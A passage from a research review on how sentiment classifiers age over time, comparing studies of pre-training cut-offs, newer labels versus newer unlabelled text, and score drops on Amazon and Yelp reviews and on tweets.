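RoBERTa's pre-training cut-off falls between LongEval's two later test sets, so only the 2021 tweets are newer than its pre-training text. If a single test set includes text from before and after the cut-off, the tester can split it by month and report a score for each part.

Many published cut-offs for pre-training text are estimates. Agarwal and Nenkova listed the text collections behind four pre-trained models, but for nearly all of the collections they could give only the year of publication. The text in a collection can't be newer than that year, but it may be older. Wikipedia is especially hard to date because editors keep rewriting it, so an article from 2005 may contain a sentence from 2018.

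Pre-training data can also include the test texts themselves, which is a separate problem. Amazon shows a star rating next to each review, so a collection of web pages may contain both a test review and its correct label. Deleting the test reviews from the collection before pre-training solves this, but the model will still have learned from other text written in the same year.

A clean test of whether a classifier holds up must use only texts newer than the cut-off. If the score drops, the test can't show whether the labels, the pre-training text or both are responsible, because both have aged. To separate the two causes, testers need to compare four versions of the classifier on the same later texts, one for each combination of older or newer pre-training text and older or newer labels.

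### Classifiers without pre-training

Agarwal and Nenkova also trained neural networks from scratch, without any pre-training. The table shows the average change in F1 since each classifier's first test, with an asterisk where the change is statistically significant:

| Task | No pre-training | GloVe | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking names in tweets | −6.6* | −1.3 | +3.2 |
| Sorting news articles by section | −5.7* | −2.7* | −3.7* |
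| Restoring capital letters | −1.5* | −0.6* | −1.1 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | −0.2 | +0.8 | +2.5* |

Without pre-training, the classifiers deteriorated significantly on every task except sentiment. This suggests that sentiment classifiers don't need pre-training to stay stable, at least on Amazon reviews.

The sentiment classifiers were poor to begin with, though, so their scores had little room to fall. The one trained on reviews from 2001–2003 had an F1 of 41.6 on negative reviews in its first test. Labeling every review negative would score about 33, since about 20% of the reviews are negative. The average also does not show a loss over the longest gap. By 2016–2018 the same classifier had fallen to 37.7, while one trained on labels from 2013–2015 scored 59.7.

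The news articles show that overlap does not guarantee stability. They date from 1987–2004, well before the cut-offs of GloVe and RoBERTa, yet classifiers built on both models deteriorated significantly.

Agarwal and Nenkova then looked at the reviews from 2016–2018, the only part of the Amazon data that some models had not covered in pre-training. GloVe's text ends by 2014 and ELMo's by 2011. If overlap with the pre-training text had been raising the scores, they should have fallen on these reviews. Instead, the average gain since the first test was 1.0 point for GloVe, compared with 0.8 over all the later periods, and 3.1 for GloVe and ELMo combined, compared with 2.6.

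Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that overlap makes little difference to the trends, and that experiments without it are desirable but not essential. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests. RoBERTa's scores also rose over the years, so the later reviews may have been easier, which could hide a small loss from outdated pre-training. Ruling this out would require comparing two versions of one model that differ only in the date of their pre-training text.

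### Adding newer unlabelled text

Pre-training two copies of a model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most researchers take an existing model and continue its pre-training on text from a chosen period. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, did this with Reddit comments from March 2017 through February 2020. The task was to predict which of five political forums a comment came from.

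They gave BERT a million unlabelled comments from two news forums, either spread evenly over all 36 months or all from the month of the test. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 labelled comments, chosen in the same two ways. The scores are average macro-F1, and guessing would give 20:

| Unlabelled text added to BERT | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 45.4 |
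| Comments from all months | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| Comments from the test month | 43.8 | 46.1 |

In Röttger and Pierrehumbert's experiments, labels from the test month added about 2.2 points to the score. Extra unlabelled Reddit text added about 0.6, and its date made almost no difference. When they used only 2,000 labelled comments, the extra text helped more than labels from the test month. Unlabelled comments from all months raised the score from 36.0 to 39.1, while labels from the test month raised it only to 37.6. The date of the unlabelled text still didn't matter.

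BERT did learn something from the newer comments, because it became about 1% better at predicting hidden words in comments from the same month. More than a third of that improvement came from proper nouns, which made up less than 5% of the hidden words. "Kavanaugh" was one of them. In October 2018, when the US Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court, the last part of his name appeared in 67 of the 5,000 test comments. But people in all five forums were discussing him, so the name didn't help tell the forums apart. Names that appeared in only one forum were usually too rare to be useful.

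The same reasoning applies to sentiment. After Donald Trump fired his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, in March 2018, one Reddit user expressed sympathy for Tillerson and another insulted him. A model that has learned who Tillerson is must still infer each user's attitude from the other words in the comment.

However, the comparison model's million comments were spread over 36 months, so about 28,000 of them came from the test month. The experiment therefore shows that more text from that month doesn't help, but not how well BERT would have done with older comments alone.

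To compare older with newer text, Luu and colleagues continued GPT-2's pre-training on unlabelled text from either the earliest or the latest period of each collection. The first three columns of numbers below are for classifiers trained on the oldest labels and tested on the latest period. The last column shows how much newer labels helped when GPT-2 had no extra pre-training.

| Task | With older text | With newer text | Gain from newer text | Gain from newer labels |
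|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 54.0 | 53.5 | −0.5 | 35.8 |
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 47.5 | 50.8 | 3.3 | 29.6 |
| Type of a scientific term | 66.4 | 66.8 | 0.4 | 15.3 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 68.8 | 86.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Framing of a news article | 31.8 | 30.0 | −1.8 | 7.4 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 69.6 | 68.9 | −0.7 | 5.7 |
| News summarisation | 29.1 | 28.9 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
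| Stars of a Yelp review | 60.1 | 62.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

On most tasks, newer labels helped far more than newer unlabelled text, and the newer text slightly lowered the score on half of them. Luu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat newer unlabelled text as a substitute for newer labels.

The conference task appears to be a large exception, though its scores are erratic. Adding the newest text helped a lot in one case but lowered the score from 85.0 to 79.4 when the classifier already had the newest labels. Unstable training may be responsible, since it is hard to see why the same text would have such different effects.

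The Yelp result matters more here because it is the only one about sentiment and it reverses the usual pattern. With old labels and no extra text, the classifier scored 58.3. Adding older reviews raised the score to 60.1, and adding newer ones raised it to 62.3. About half of the four-point gain therefore came from adding restaurant reviews of any age, and half from using newer ones. With new labels, both kinds of extra text gave 62.3. A two-point difference from one pair of years is weak evidence, but it suggests that the advice to prefer labels over text may not apply to reviews.

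Agarwal and Nenkova found a smaller benefit on Amazon reviews. Continuing pre-training on one later period's reviews before fine-tuning made performance much worse, probably because there was too little text. When they fine-tuned on the old labels both before and after the extra pre-training, F1 rose by 1.4 points for BERT and 0.3 for RoBERTa, while new labels raised it by 4.7 and 2.5. They didn't try the same procedure with older reviews, so even these small gains may have come from the kind of text rather than its date.

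### Tweets older than the models

For Twitter, Loureiro and colleagues built the longest series of updated models. They continued RoBERTa's pre-training on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then on another 4.2 million every quarter. To measure how well each model fitted new tweets, they used a version of perplexity for models that fill in hidden words. Without updates, perplexity rose by almost 10% in a year.

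The date of the added tweets mattered more than their number. On tweets from the last quarter of 2021, perplexity was 5.14 for the model updated to early 2020 and 4.46 for the one updated to the end of 2021. On tweets from early 2020, the two models were almost equal, at 4.52 and 4.47. If the newer model's advantage came mainly from having more training text, it should have had a clear lead on the older tweets too.

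The updates made almost no difference to sentiment classification. Average recall was 73.2 for the 2019 model and 73.7 for a 2021 version. *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) retested all twelve models released up to September 2022, with five training runs for each. Macro-F1 on sentiment was 71.8 for the 2019 model, and no later model beat it by more than 0.31 points. A large version of BERTweet, another Twitter model, scored 72.0 without any updates.

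But the sentiment tweets in this benchmark date from 2018 or earlier, before the cut-off of every model in the series. The results therefore show that updates don't make a model worse at classifying old tweets, but not whether they help with new ones, which is the reason for making them. Attanasio and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may be unsuitable for judging updates. Ushio and Camacho-Collados can't settle the question for sentiment either, since all their models' pre-training text covers the test period.

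Attanasio and colleagues did test their models on 3,000 tweets from within the period of the updates, though for hate speech rather than sentiment. The tweets come from the weeks around the US presidential election of November 2020. The model updated to the end of that quarter did worst, although its pre-training text matched the dates of the test tweets best. They suspect that the tweets posted just after the election misled it. This result comes from one unusual event and may not generalize, but it doesn't support the idea that matching the dates is enough.

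### When newer text has helped

Newer unlabelled text has clearly helped in some other tests. Liu and Ritter's ELMo-based name tagger held up much better on 2020 news when its pre-training text was newer. On LongEval's 2024 collection of climate-change tweets, continued pre-training reduced the drop in performance over time.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect newer pre-training text to help when the new words are tied to one class, as when a regional event helps to identify a regional news site. This would fit both cases. A name tagger has to recognise new names, so text that contains them is directly relevant to its task. In the climate debate, a new slogan or hashtag may be used only by believers or only by deniers, whereas a new brand name in product reviews can appear in praise or in complaints.

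The extra climate tweets may have helped the classifier because of their subject, whatever their date, just as Reddit comments from any month helped on Reddit. Separating the two effects would require a second model given the same number of older climate tweets. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect the date to matter more over decades than over the three years they studied, because slow changes in the language would add to the effect of news events.

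### GPT-3 and T5 on later tweets

A zero-shot prompt uses no labels that could go out of date, so it helps check whether the later texts are just harder to classify. In *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning on the LongEval tweets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, Google's T5 and two smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on tweets from 2016. They prompted davinci, the largest GPT-3, either without examples or with fifteen from 2016.

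The table shows macro-F1 on the human-labelled test sets. The last column averages the RPDs for 2018 and 2021.

| Classifier | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | Average RPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base, fine-tuned | 72.7 | 67.0 | 68.7 | −6.7% |
| RoBERTa large, fine-tuned | 74.2 | 67.9 | 68.1 | −8.4% |
| T5 base, fine-tuned | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 | −7.1% |
| T5 large, fine-tuned | 74.7 | 68.2 | 72.5 | −5.8% |
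| GPT-3 babbage, fine-tuned | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.5 | −5.8% |
| GPT-3 curie, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | −5.1% |
| GPT-3 davinci, fifteen examples | 72.8 | 66.4 | 65.6 | −9.3% |
| GPT-3 davinci, no examples | 70.6 | 63.2 | 64.7 | −9.4% |

T5 base won the contest, and T5 large, which Medina-Alias and Şimşek tested afterwards, did better. GPT-3 without examples had the largest drop, 7.4 points between 2016 and 2018, even though it had no 2016 labels to go out of date. Both years are also well before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. The most likely explanation is that the 2018 tweets were harder. GPT-3 also kept answering "neutral", although the contest allowed only "positive" and "negative", so a larger share of ambiguous tweets would have hurt it especially.

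If the later tweets were harder for every model, the fine-tuned classifiers' smaller average drops give no sign that their old labels hurt them. There is also little sign that pre-training coverage mattered. RoBERTa and T5 both date from 2019, so their pre-training text predates the 2021 tweets, yet all four classifiers built on them scored higher on the 2021 tweets than on the 2018 ones.

These comparisons are fragile because each test set has only about a thousand tweets. The contest's official ranking also gives different scores for the RoBERTa baseline (74.6, 68.4 and 65.5). By those figures, its average drop is 10.3%, larger than GPT-3's, and it did worse in 2021 than in 2018. This study therefore doesn't show that prompted models age faster than fine-tuned ones.

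Medina-Alias and Şimşek also tracked T5's scores during fine-tuning. After a few hundred steps, it had learned to stop answering "neutral". Further training on the 2016 tweets lowered its scores on later tweets. They attribute this drop to T5 losing some of what it learned in pre-training. A developer with only old labels may therefore do better to stop fine-tuning early.

### Cut-offs of today's prompted models

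The developer of a large model usually states a single cut-off date, but the training text includes less about the last months before that date, because people go on writing about an event for years. Some sources may also end earlier than others, and later stages of training can add newer examples. A tester should leave a gap of several months between the stated cut-off and the first test text.

Providers also change models without renaming them. If a tester labels the 2024 reviews in March and the 2026 reviews in June, a different model may have produced the second set of labels. To avoid this, the tester should request a fixed, dated version, shuffle the two sets together and label them in one run. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids silent changes altogether. The tester should also switch off web search, which can give the model information from after its cut-off.

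Few researchers have tested current large models on sentiment text written after the models' training cut-off. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) describes the effect of time on classifiers as an open question even in the era of large language models. The yearly hate speech test of GPT-4o described earlier includes no posts from after that model's cut-off, because the posts end in 2022 and the cut-off is October 2023.

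Some recent work reports large drops in accuracy but does not settle the matter. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports results on 12,279 social media posts about major events. The largest drops were 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election. COVID-19 posts can be a clean test for a model whose pre-training ended in 2019, but current large models have years of text about the pandemic in their training data.

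A better test would use two versions of a model with different cut-offs and give both of them texts from before and after the earlier one. Here is an example with invented accuracies:

| Model's cut-off | Reviews from 2023 | Reviews from 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| End of 2025 | 90 | 89 | −1 |

The newer model scores higher in both years, and both models score lower on the 2025 reviews. The older model's score drops by three points more, which estimates the effect of having no pre-training text from 2024 and 2025. The estimate assumes that harder reviews lower both scores equally, so the two models should be as similar as possible in size and design.

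## Results on product and restaurant reviews

The studies below cover Amazon and Yelp reviews from 1997 to 2023. Fine-tuned classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa did at least as well on later reviews as on earlier ones, although training on newer labels would have made them slightly more accurate. Results for older methods were mixed, and the most recent study, which did not use fine-tuning, found a small drop in performance.

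### Word counts on Amazon reviews

Lukes and Søgaard (2018), in *Sentiment analysis under temporal shift*, used Amazon reviews from 2001 to July 2014 and counted three stars or fewer as negative. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word or two-word phrase a positive or negative weight and adds the weights up. They trained it on reviews from either 2001–2004 or 2008–2011 and tested both versions on reviews from 2012–2014. (Agarwal and Nenkova give the test period as 2012–2015, but the collection ends in 2014.)

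The classifier averaged 85.9% accuracy when trained on the older labels and 87.7% when trained on the newer ones. Lukes and Søgaard tested both versions on reviews from the same period, so the 1.8-point difference is the gain from training on newer labels rather than the deterioration they describe. The older version might have scored no better on reviews from 2005.

To find out why newer labels helped, they first compared vocabularies. The older training reviews shared 11.2% of their words and phrases with the test reviews, and the newer ones shared 15.4%, a difference they considered too small to explain the result. They then gave every classifier the same 5,000 words and phrases, the most frequent from 2001, and the ones trained on newer labels still did better. New vocabulary is therefore an unlikely cause, though a change in the mix of positive and negative reviews could still have contributed.

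Their explanation is that words change polarity. They trained a classifier on each year's reviews and ranked the words by how positive their weights were. Between 2001 and 2008, "highly", as in "highly recommended", stayed in the top six, "great" rose from 11th to second, and "incredible" fell from ninth to 126th. "Polarity shift" is a strong term for this, since "incredible" still counted as positive in 2008 and was only weaker evidence of a positive review.

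Lukes and Søgaard used these trends to choose words for a classifier limited to 100 positive and 100 negative words or phrases. The ordinary version kept those with the largest weights in reviews from 2001–2008. For the other version, they compared each word's average rank in 2001–2003 with its average in 2006–2008 and projected the change forward. They then dropped words that were likely to leave the top 100 and added words that were likely to enter it, which replaced about a tenth of the list.

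| Test year | Words chosen by past weight | Words chosen by projected weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| 2011 | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| 2012 | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| 2013 | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| 2014 | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The projection added 0.4 points on average. The middle column is a more suitable test for deterioration because it follows one training period through five later years. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points over those years. This may be because positive reviews, which are usually easier to classify, became more common, but the table shows no sign that the classifier got worse.

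### Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2017

Huang and Paul also used word counts. They divided Yelp's restaurant and hotel reviews into four periods and trained on the same number from each. These are the F1 scores, weighted by class size, of classifiers trained and tested on the same period:

| Period | Restaurants | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| 2009–2011 | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| 2012–2014 | 88.4 | 83.3 |
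| 2015–2017 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

Old labels can't affect these scores, because each classifier had labels from its own period. Huang and Paul suggest that something about how people write reviews made sentiment easier to detect. They did not see the same rise in Amazon music reviews.

Their selection of reviews may partly explain this result. They discarded reviews that no reader had marked as useful, and reviews from 2017 had much less time to collect such votes than reviews from 2007, so the later reviews that passed may have been unusually clear. A growing majority of positive reviews would also raise a weighted F1.

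Classifiers trained on old labels did not show this improvement. In Huang and Paul's matrix, the restaurant classifier trained on 2006–2008 scored 82.9 on reviews from that period and 81.4 on reviews from 2015–2017, and the hotel classifier fell from 82.3 to 79.0. Any benefit from easier reviews was therefore too small to offset the age of the labels.

They also tried to make classifiers less dependent on the period. They gave each word one weight shared by all periods and an extra weight for each training period, and the classifier used only the shared weights to label reviews from the final period. F1 on that period rose from 83.1 to 87.9 for restaurants, from 88.6 to 89.2 for hotels and from 89.5 to 92.4 for music. Like the projected word list, this method favours evidence that stays reliable across years, but the gain on restaurant reviews was much larger.

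### BERT trained on a million reviews

The appendices of *WILDS* contain two larger tests, in which BERT predicts the number of stars. For the Amazon test, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on 4,000 reviews per year from 2014 to 2018. Accuracy was 76.0% on the later reviews and 75.0% on the training reviews. Models usually do better on examples they have trained on, so the later reviews were probably easier.

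A second model, trained on reviews from 2014–2018, did slightly better on the same test reviews. Its lead was 0.7 points in 2014 and 1.1 points in 2018. With 4,000 reviews a year, chance could explain a gap of this size in any single year, but the second model was ahead in every year.

The Yelp test used a million reviews from 2006–2013 for training. Accuracy was 71.4% on these reviews and 76.0% on reviews from 2014–2019. Newer labels helped more on Yelp than on Amazon. The gap was largest in 2018, when the model trained on older labels scored 76.7% and the one trained on newer labels scored 79.6%. Luu and colleagues found almost no gain from newer labels on Yelp, with a loss of only 0.26 points per period. They used GPT-2, far fewer reviews and a different metric, so the two results don't contradict each other, but newer labels may still help on Yelp.

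Changing the type of product can matter more than changing the year. Another *WILDS* test trained BERT on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics. Its accuracy on clothing reviews was 75.2%, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews. The equivalent gap for pet supplies was 2.0 points. If a shop sells more clothing every year, its classifier may become less accurate even if people write about each product as before. A tester can check this by reporting a separate score for each category.

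The average drop of 20% that Yao and colleagues found is no guide to reviews, because their benchmark contains none.

### Amazon labels up to fifteen years old

The oldest labeled data comes from Agarwal and Nenkova, who sampled 40,000 Amazon reviews from each year from 2001 to 2018 and grouped them into six three-year periods. The table shows F1 on negative reviews. The first two columns of scores are for a classifier trained on reviews from 2001–2003, and the third is for one trained on reviews from 2013–2015.

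| Classifier built on | Old labels, tested on 2004–2006 | Old labels, tested on 2016–2018 | Newer labels, tested on 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 |
| GloVe and ELMo | 55.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 |
| BERT | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |

With RoBERTa, the old classifier's score rose 4.0 points over twelve years, and training on newer labels would have added another 5.0. With GloVe, the old classifier's score fell 2.1 points, and training on newer labels would have added 21.9.

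Newer labels helped less when the pre-trained model was better. Replacing the model also helped more than replacing the labels. On the 2016–2018 reviews, switching from GloVe to RoBERTa with the old labels raised F1 by 31.1 points, while keeping GloVe and using new labels raised it by 21.9.

These differences look smaller in terms of accuracy. Agarwal and Nenkova also report macro-F1, the average of the two classes, from which the F1 on positive reviews follows. For RoBERTa with old labels on the 2016–2018 reviews, macro-F1 was 84.7, so the positive class had an F1 of 2 × 84.7 − 73.9 = 95.5. With two classes, the two F1 scores determine the error rate:

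error rate = 2 / (1/(1 − F1 negative) + 1/(1 − F1 positive))

= 2 / (1/0.261 + 1/0.045) = 0.077

Accuracy was therefore about 92.3%, and the same calculation gives about 93.4% with newer labels. The five-point gain in F1 corresponds to about one point of accuracy because negative reviews are only about a fifth of the total.

### Why later reviews might be easier

A change in the proportions of positive and negative reviews can't explain RoBERTa's improvement, because its F1 rose for both classes, from 69.9 to 73.9 on negative reviews and from 92.1 to 95.5 on positive ones. The GloVe classifier's F1 rose from 88.3 to 92.0 on positive reviews but fell from 44.9 to 42.8 on negative ones. A shrinking share of negative reviews could have produced the apparent decline.

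Something else must have made the later reviews easier for RoBERTa to classify. The mix of star ratings within the negative class, which covers one to three stars, may have changed. If angry one-star reviews replaced some of the lukewarm three-star ones, the negative class would be easier to recognise even if its size stayed the same.

Review length could also have affected the results. The classifiers received only the first 50 words of each review, which may be all of a short review but only the introduction of a long one. If people began to write shorter reviews, perhaps because more of them used phones, the input would have included the reviewer's verdict more often.

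Pre-training on text from the same years is a less likely explanation, because the classifier built on GloVe and ELMo, which were not trained on text from 2016–2018, also improved. A tester could choose among these explanations by comparing reviews from each period that have the same number of stars and similar lengths.

### Frozen models on reviews up to 2023

*Drift Happens* (July 2026) uses the most recent reviews, and its results are less favourable. It groups Amazon reviews from seven product categories by half-year, from 2014 to 2023. The score is the squared error in the predicted number of stars, with equal weight for each star level, so lower is better.

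The study's question is whether frozen pre-trained models hold up better than models trained end to end. Freezing a model means leaving its internal numbers unchanged and training only a small addition that turns its output into a rating. The text experiments can't answer the question because they all use frozen models. One group of experiments adds a single layer with 769 adjustable numbers to models such as BERT. The other adds a larger network, with up to 2.2 million adjustable numbers, to a frozen RoBERTa. Neither group includes ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the pre-trained model itself.

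The table shows some of the models trained on reviews up to mid-2017:

| Model | Error in the first half of 2017 | Average error from mid-2017 to 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with a small transformer | 0.625 | 0.748 | 0.123 |
| RoBERTa with a two-layer recurrent network | 0.654 | 0.789 | 0.136 |
| RoBERTa with a small network that ignores word order | 0.723 | 0.812 | 0.089 |
| DeBERTa-v3 with one layer | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.056 |
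| RoBERTa with one layer | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.068 |
| BERT with one layer | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.055 |

All 19 models trained up to that date did worse on later reviews, and so did all 19 trained up to mid-2020. This is clear evidence of deterioration, but the loss is small in practical terms. For the transformer in the first row, the typical distance from the true rating (the square root of the error) rose from 0.79 to 0.86 stars.

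Models with a single added layer generally lost less accuracy, but they started out less accurate. *Drift Happens* concludes that the best model at training time is often the least robust later, and advises developers to consider how long they will wait before retraining. On reviews, however, the transformer's error was still lower than DeBERTa's after 2017, even though it had grown more than twice as much. A developer who chose DeBERTa for its stability would have had larger errors in both periods.

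The loss also appeared quickly. For models trained up to mid-2020, the average increase in error over the next three years or so was between 0.073 and 0.094, depending on the type of model. For models trained up to mid-2023, it was between 0.039 and 0.076 in the few remaining months of data. Language rarely changes that quickly, so other factors may have contributed. The same-period test reviews are a random 30% of each half-year, so many of them probably concern products that also appear in the training reviews. This would make the same-period error too low and add to the apparent loss as soon as models are tested on a later period. The reviews from the last few months may also have been unusually hard to classify.

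Weighting star levels equally may help explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. If five-star reviews become more common and are easy to classify, overall accuracy can rise while the average error across star levels gets worse. A tester can see both effects by reporting accuracy for each star level.

### When customers use the stars differently

Customers' standards for star ratings can change over time. Suppose a review that says "works fine, but the battery could be better" used to come with three stars and now comes with four. If a test counts three stars as negative and four as positive, a classifier that still labels this text negative is now wrong, even though its meaning has not changed.

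If 1% of all reviews moved from three stars to four in this way, a classifier that had labelled those reviews correctly would lose one percentage point of accuracy, about as much as RoBERTa gained from newer labels. Some or all of that gain could therefore come from learning how customers now use the stars, rather than how they now write.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. A company needs the new standard to predict ratings, but may prefer the old one for finding complaints, because the customer is still unhappy about the battery.

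To measure whether customers' star ratings have become more generous, a tester can show people a few hundred reviews from each period, shuffled and without their stars, and ask them to guess the ratings. If their guesses are one star too low more often for recent reviews, customers have probably become more generous. It takes less work to repeat the comparison between adapted and unadapted classifiers using only one-star and five-star reviews. If the gain from adaptation then disappears, it probably came from reviews near the boundary between positive and negative, although the wording of lukewarm reviews may also have changed.

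The people who write reviews can also change. If a website starts letting customers leave star ratings without text, those with little to say may stop writing reviews. The remaining reviews would express stronger opinions and be easier to classify, but the classifier would be no better at recognising lukewarm ones.

### The value of newer labels

The gains from newer labels can be compared across most of these studies using accuracy. The figures for Agarwal and Nenkova come from the conversion above.

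| Study and classifier | Test reviews | Accuracy with older labels | Accuracy with newer labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukes and Søgaard, word counts | Amazon, 2012–2014 | 85.9% | 87.7% | 1.8 |
| Agarwal and Nenkova, GloVe | Amazon, 2016–2018 | 86.0% | 89.3% | 3.3 |
| Agarwal and Nenkova, BERT | Amazon, 2016–2018 | 90.2% | 92.5% | 2.3 |
| Agarwal and Nenkova, RoBERTa | Amazon, 2016–2018 | 92.3% | 93.4% | 1.1 |
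| *WILDS*, BERT, five star levels | Yelp, 2018 | 76.7% | 79.6% | 2.9 |

The Yelp row shows the year with the largest gain, so it overstates the usual benefit. A one-point gain can still be worth the cost of newer labels. With RoBERTa, they would have removed about one error in seven.

The evidence supports using a fine-tuned classifier on reviews for several years without expecting a sharp fall in accuracy, provided that the website and range of products stay much the same, but it doesn't show that old labels are as good as new ones. The evidence is weaker for reviews written now, because the fine-tuning tests end in 2018 or 2019, before chatbots could write reviews, and the pre-training text of BERT and RoBERTa covers most or all of the test years. The only study here with reviews from the 2020s found a loss, but it didn't test fine-tuning.

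## Results on tweets and financial posts

Sentiment classifiers have generally held up less well on social media than on reviews. Estimated losses on tweets range from zero to about nine points over two to five years. On posts about shares, some classifiers lost four or five points in a month.

### Tweets and book reviews in one experiment

The best direct comparison of tweets and reviews is *Building for Tomorrow*, in which Alkhalifa and colleagues ran the same experiment on three collections:

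| | Emoji tweets | Gender-equality tweets | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2013–2020 | 2014–2019 | 2000–2018 |
| Classes | Positive or negative | Supports or opposes | Five stars or one star |
| Source of labels | Emojis | Hashtags | The reviewers' ratings |
| Training texts per year | 74,850 | 35,100 | 19,650 |
| Test texts per year | 14,970 | 9,000 | 3,930 |

They took word representations from six pre-trained models, including GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained a separate small network on each year's texts. They then tested every network on texts from every year, both earlier and later.

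They also tracked "emerging" words, which nobody in the collection had used in an earlier year, and "dying" words, which disappear for good after at least two years of use. Both were rare in the book reviews, more common in the emoji tweets and most common in the gender-equality tweets, even though those are all about one subject. In both tweet collections, about 60% of the vocabulary appeared in only one year. This figure exaggerates how unusual tweets are, because it counts distinct words, so a misspelling that one person used once counts as much as "good".

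The losses followed the same order, with the largest on gender-equality tweets. BERT, the best model there, scored more than 10% lower on tweets from five years after the training year than on tweets from the training year. All six models lost a little on emoji tweets from later years. Scores on book reviews stayed level or rose in later years, even with 18 years between training and test.

The five-year figure for gender equality is less reliable than it looks because the collection runs only from 2014 to 2019, so the figure comes entirely from classifiers trained on 2014 tweets and tested on 2019 tweets. Unusually hard tweets in 2019 could explain it, but then classifiers trained on 2019 and tested on 2014 should have done well, and BERT lost more than 15% in that test. A real difference between the two years is more likely, unless the 2019 hashtag labels were especially poor, which would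 have hurt both results.

Alkhalifa and colleagues suggest using vocabulary to estimate how much a classifier's performance drops on later texts that have no labels. Their "familiarity score" divides the number of distinct words that the training and test texts share by the number that appear only in the test texts. If the test tweets contain 10,000 distinct words and 8,000 also appear in the training tweets, the score is 8,000 / 2,000 = 4. The score's correlation with classifier performance was 0.54 for gender equality, 0.49 for emoji tweets and 0.58 for books. It accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in performance, so it is only a rough guide.

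### Does the best model stay the best?

In *Building for Tomorrow*, the model that scored best on texts from the same year as its training data usually scored best on later texts too. Alkhalifa and colleagues therefore advise developers with labels from only one year to choose the model that does best on that year. The best model varied by collection, though. BERT led on gender equality but did poorly on emoji tweets, where RoBERTa led.

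Model rankings sometimes change over time. Thomas and colleagues found that testers picked the best future language model more often when their evaluation took time into account, which would be impossible if the order never changed. Rankings also changed somewhat in the yearly hate speech scores published by Di Bonaventura and colleagues. In 2017 the open model FLAN-T5-xl had the highest macro-F1, 0.754 against 0.749 for GPT-4o. By 2022 GPT-4o led by 0.672 to 0.660, and Perspective API had risen from eighth place to fourth. The change at the top is tiny, though, and the shift in the label mix described earlier would favour models that rarely label a post hateful.

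### LongEval 2023: two and five years later

For LongEval 2023, Alkhalifa and colleagues supplied 49,608 emoji-labelled training tweets from February 2014 to December 2016. The three test sets had human labels and 908 tweets each, from 2016, 2018 and January to August 2021. These are the macro-F1 scores of the organisers' baseline and the four entries:

| Classifier | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | RPD after two years | RPD after five years |
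|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, the organisers' baseline | 74.6 | 68.4 | 65.5 | −8.3% | −12.2% |
| T5, the winner | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 | −8.7% | −5.5% |
| Team Cordyceps | 72.5 | 67.7 | 67.5 | −6.6% | −6.8% |
| Team saroyehun | 72.0 | 66.7 | 68.7 | −7.3% | −4.6% |
| Team pakapro | 50.3 | 46.5 | 49.1 | −7.6% | −2.4% |

With test sets of this size, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two years is about four points. The first four classifiers lost between 4.8 and 6.4 points from 2016 to 2018, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. But all four labelled the same tweets, so their drops are not independent findings. The 2018 tweets may have been harder to classify, since GPT-3's score also fell even though it used no old labels.

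The 2021 scores also suggest that ageing labels were not the main cause of the first drop. If they had been, the scores should have kept falling, but three of the five classifiers did better on the 2021 tweets than on the 2018 ones, and a fourth barely changed.

The classifier pakapro lost the least performance over five years, but its F1 was only about 50, which is what guessing would achieve with two classes of similar size. A score that low has little room to fall, so the small loss is weak evidence for the organisers' claim that pakapro is promising for long-term use.

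The baseline fell from first place in 2016 to fourth in 2021, but this is weak evidence against the stable rankings in *Building for Tomorrow*, because Medina-Alias and Şimşek trained their own RoBERTa on the same tweets and it scored 68.7 on the 2021 set. That score would have put it roughly level with second place.

Medina-Alias and Şimşek also ran an automatic topic classifier over the test sets to check whether the topics had changed. Tweets about daily life fell from 62.5% in 2016 to 55.0% in 2018 and 48.8% in 2021. News fell slightly from 4.5% to 3.6%, then rose to 8.4%, probably because of the pandemic. By topic, the 2021 tweets differed most from those of 2016, but for most of the classifiers the drop in performance had already happened by 2018. Changes in broad topics therefore don't explain the pattern, though the subjects within each topic may also have changed.

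### LongEval 2024: a stance task

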